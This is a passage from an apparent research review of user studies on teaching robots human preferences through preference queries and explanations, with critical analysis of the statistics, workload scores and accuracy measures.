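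Another limit was that the participant who wanted the spatula exception could teach it but could not check whether the network had learned it. To keep the display simple, the slider for the stove feature changed only the heat and held the utensil fixed.

### Six questions about an assigned goal

Ratings can't show how accurate a learned reward is, because only the person has access to the preference it should match. Tung and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of CRED by assigning the preference. They told 25 people from a university campus that a robot carrying coffee across a table should avoid passing over electronics, and that a delivery robot should avoid asphalt roads. They also mentioned that routes over grass might use more energy.

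For each task, each person answered six preference queries with CRED and six with each of two other methods from the simulations, in random order. Each query showed its two motions as arrows drawn over the scene. The researchers calculated the correlation between the learned reward and the assigned one, as they had with simulated users.

| Median over 25 people | CRED | Random motions, random scenes | Single best guess, fixed scene |
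|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with assigned reward, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with assigned reward, deliveries | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

After a correction for multiple comparisons, CRED did significantly better than both methods on every measure except accuracy on the table task. There, its accuracy was not significantly higher than that of random motions in random scenes, although the medians were 0.97 and 0.75. Tung and colleagues report a few outliers under both methods, and suggest that some people didn't follow the instructions.

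A few outliers could explain this. The researchers used a signed-rank test, which gives the most weight to the people whose results differ most between methods. If 21 people did better with CRED, but the four with the largest differences did better with random motions, the p-value would be about 0.07 even before the correction. The typical person probably taught the robot more accurately with CRED, but the test doesn't show how reliably that happens.

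In the assigned table reward, the weight on electronics is −2, the weight on path length is −1, and the weights on fruit and accessories are each −0.1. If all the features varied over equal ranges, a robot that avoided electronics and ignored everything else would have a correlation of 0.89 with this reward. CRED's correlation of 0.97 is higher, which suggests that the robot also learned something about path length.

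For deliveries, the weights are −5 on asphalt, −2 on grass, −1 on path length and −0.1 on the other two surfaces. Under the same assumption, a robot that only avoided asphalt would score 0.91, compared with CRED's median of 0.78 after six questions. The typical delivery robot may therefore have matched the assigned reward less well than one told only to avoid asphalt.

The participants were only partly to blame for this, because the instructions covered what to avoid but not how long a detour was worth taking. Two people could follow them perfectly and still disagree about whether a long route on paved roads was better than a short one with a stretch of asphalt. The score counts any departure from the researchers' weights as an error, even a reasonable difference of opinion.

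On the table task, people seem to have done better than the simulated users, whose average correlation took about 10 questions to pass 0.95. But the simulated average covers ten very different rewards, while the people all taught the same one, and the people's result is a median, which is little affected by the few who did badly.

### Telling people what the robot is unsure about

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, telling the person which feature to focus on often hindered learning in simulation. With real people, it helped, and so did the informed prior.

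Twelve participants compared simulated motions of a robot arm carrying coffee. The researchers gave them four objectives: to keep the mug upright, to stay low over the table, and to keep enough distance from both the laptop and the person. Every participant tried both the informed and the ordinary prior, each with and without an explanation. In each of these four conditions, they answered 10 preference queries for a robot that was uncertain about the laptop and 10 for one that was uncertain about the person, for a total of 80 answers per participant.

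The researchers used simulated motions because some of the options would be unsafe on a real arm. Filtering out the dangerous options would have left people comparing only acceptable behavior, and a robot that learns from such comparisons tends to overvalue behavior that people would reject. A kitchen robot has the same problem, because it can't safely hold its hand over a hot burner to find out whether a person objects.

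After ten answers, the informed prior and the explanation had each improved the learned reward (F(1,11) = 126.68 for the prior and 71.92 for the explanation, both p < 0.001). Used alone, they helped about equally (p = 0.98 for the difference). Together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002 for the interaction). This makes sense because the prior leads the program to choose questions about the unclear feature, and the explanation leads the person to look at that feature.

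These effects were very consistent. The average gain from using both was 5.8 times its standard deviation across people, so nearly everyone must have benefited. But the researchers had removed most of the reasons for people to differ, since all the participants had the same objectives and every robot started from the same simulated demonstrations. The program also had the correct list of unclear features, which a household robot would have to guess.

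Explanations may have worked better with people than in simulation partly because people followed them less strictly than the simulated person did. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, which suggests she was still considering them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* gives more evidence of this from people who taught by demonstration. After the robot in that study named an unclear feature, people reported emphasizing it in 23 of 24 tasks, but in 11 of those they also emphasized other features.

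People also find four features harder to weigh than one, a difficulty simulated users don't have. Average workload on a scale from 0 to 100 was about 25 without explanations and 17 with them (p = 0.002). Explanations also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and their purpose clearer (p = 0.026). They did not significantly change whether people felt the questions covered what the robot needed to learn (p = 0.113).

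Some of this ease comes from the design of the study. If the objective is to stay away from the laptop and the robot asks the person to focus on the laptop, she only has to pick the motion that stays further from it. She can answer correctly with little thought and without having any preference of her own. An explanation might help less if she had to work out how much the laptop matters to her.

When participants ranked the four combinations at the end, the differences were not significant (p = 0.23). The two with explanations had average ranks of 2.08 and 2.17, and the two without had 2.75 and 3.00. Twelve people are too few to rule out a real preference for explanations. But their comments were divided. Some participants found it easier to teach the robot when they knew what it was unclear about, whereas another said she "liked balancing" the features herself.

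People ranked the informed prior without an explanation worst on average, although the robot learned significantly more with it than with the ordinary method. People can't see the prior, and it had no effect on their workload (p = 0.99). How people rank a method is therefore a poor guide to how much the robot learns from it.

CRED's choice of questions reduced workload, probably because the other methods showed people aimless or near-identical motions. In the study of informed priors, all four combinations used information gain to choose from the same pool of motions.

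### Questions or demonstrations

Preference queries are supposed to be less work than demonstrations. To check this, *Asking Smarter Questions* compared its workload scores with those from an earlier study by the same researchers, *Robots That Know What to Ask*. In that study, a different group of 12 people taught the same coffee task by physically guiding a real robot arm through three demonstrations per task. Both groups had explanations that named the unclear feature.

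| Average workload score (0 to 100) | Preference queries | Demonstrations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Overall, without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

The only clear difference is that clicking a button takes less physical effort than moving a robot arm. The comparison found no evidence that choosing between motions is mentally easier than demonstrating one. The two groups contained different people, and one worked with a real robot while the other watched a simulation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the method. It also doesn't show which method yields more information for the same effort. The demonstrations took only around 17 seconds each, and a good demonstration can provide much more information than one choice between two motions.

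Explanations can make it easier to choose between two motions without making it easier to give a demonstration. In the demonstration study, they had no significant effect on workload (p = 0.48), perhaps because people had to move the arm through the task either way. Five people liked the explanation best, five preferred to watch the robot's current behavior before correcting it, and two preferred no guidance. One of those two said knowing what confused the robot made her "think a bit more" about how to show it.

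### Why 6, 10 and 50 answer different questions

The robots in these studies had different things to learn, so the figures of six answers for CRED, ten for the informed prior and 50 for calibrated features don't show how many answers each method needs in general.

| | Tung and colleagues | *Asking Smarter Questions* | Forsey-Smerek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 6 | 10 | 50 |
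| What the robot had to learn | All the weights in a fixed-weight reward | Mainly one weight that demonstrations had left unclear | How one feature depends on context |
| What it had at the start | No information about the person | Simulated demonstrations | The base feature |
| How the program chose questions | Searched for informative scenes and motions | Information gain, from a pool of motions | At random |
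| Whose preference | Assigned | Assigned | The person's own |
| Measure of success | Correlation with the assigned reward | Assigned reward of the motions that the robot ranked highest | The person's rating |

The researchers chose the numbers 6 and 10 in advance and measured how well the robot did after that many answers, so these numbers also aren't estimates of how many answers are enough. CRED's delivery robot clearly needed more than six. Only the study of calibrated features looked for the point where more answers stopped helping. It found that point from ratings, which may stop rising before the feature stops improving.

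Fifty answers per feature don't produce a complete reward either, because the weights still have to be learned from preference queries. A scene with three context-dependent features would take 150 answers, or 12 to 15 minutes at the expected pace, before those queries begin. It would be fairer to count minutes of a person's time than answers, because an answer about two frozen scenes takes only a few seconds, while a preference query may require the person to watch two whole motions and weigh everything that happens in them.

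The two smaller numbers don't include any learning about context, because the rewards in both studies have fixed weights. Learning how context matters takes more information. If a person's minimum distance from the stove can take four values and never decreases as the heat rises, there are 165 possible rules over eight temperatures, and six choices between two options can distinguish at most 64 of them.

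The studies also measured success in ways that are hard to combine. When researchers assign the goal, they can calculate the robot's error exactly, but the person only has to apply a rule she was given. When people teach their own preferences, the task is realistic, but their ratings of the robot may be generous or miss errors in situations they didn't inspect. A robot could also learn from some of a person's answers and be tested on predicting the rest, as in the mini-golf study of Gaussian processes. That would measure accuracy without assigning a preference, provided the test questions included situations missing from the training questions, such as a stove in a new place.
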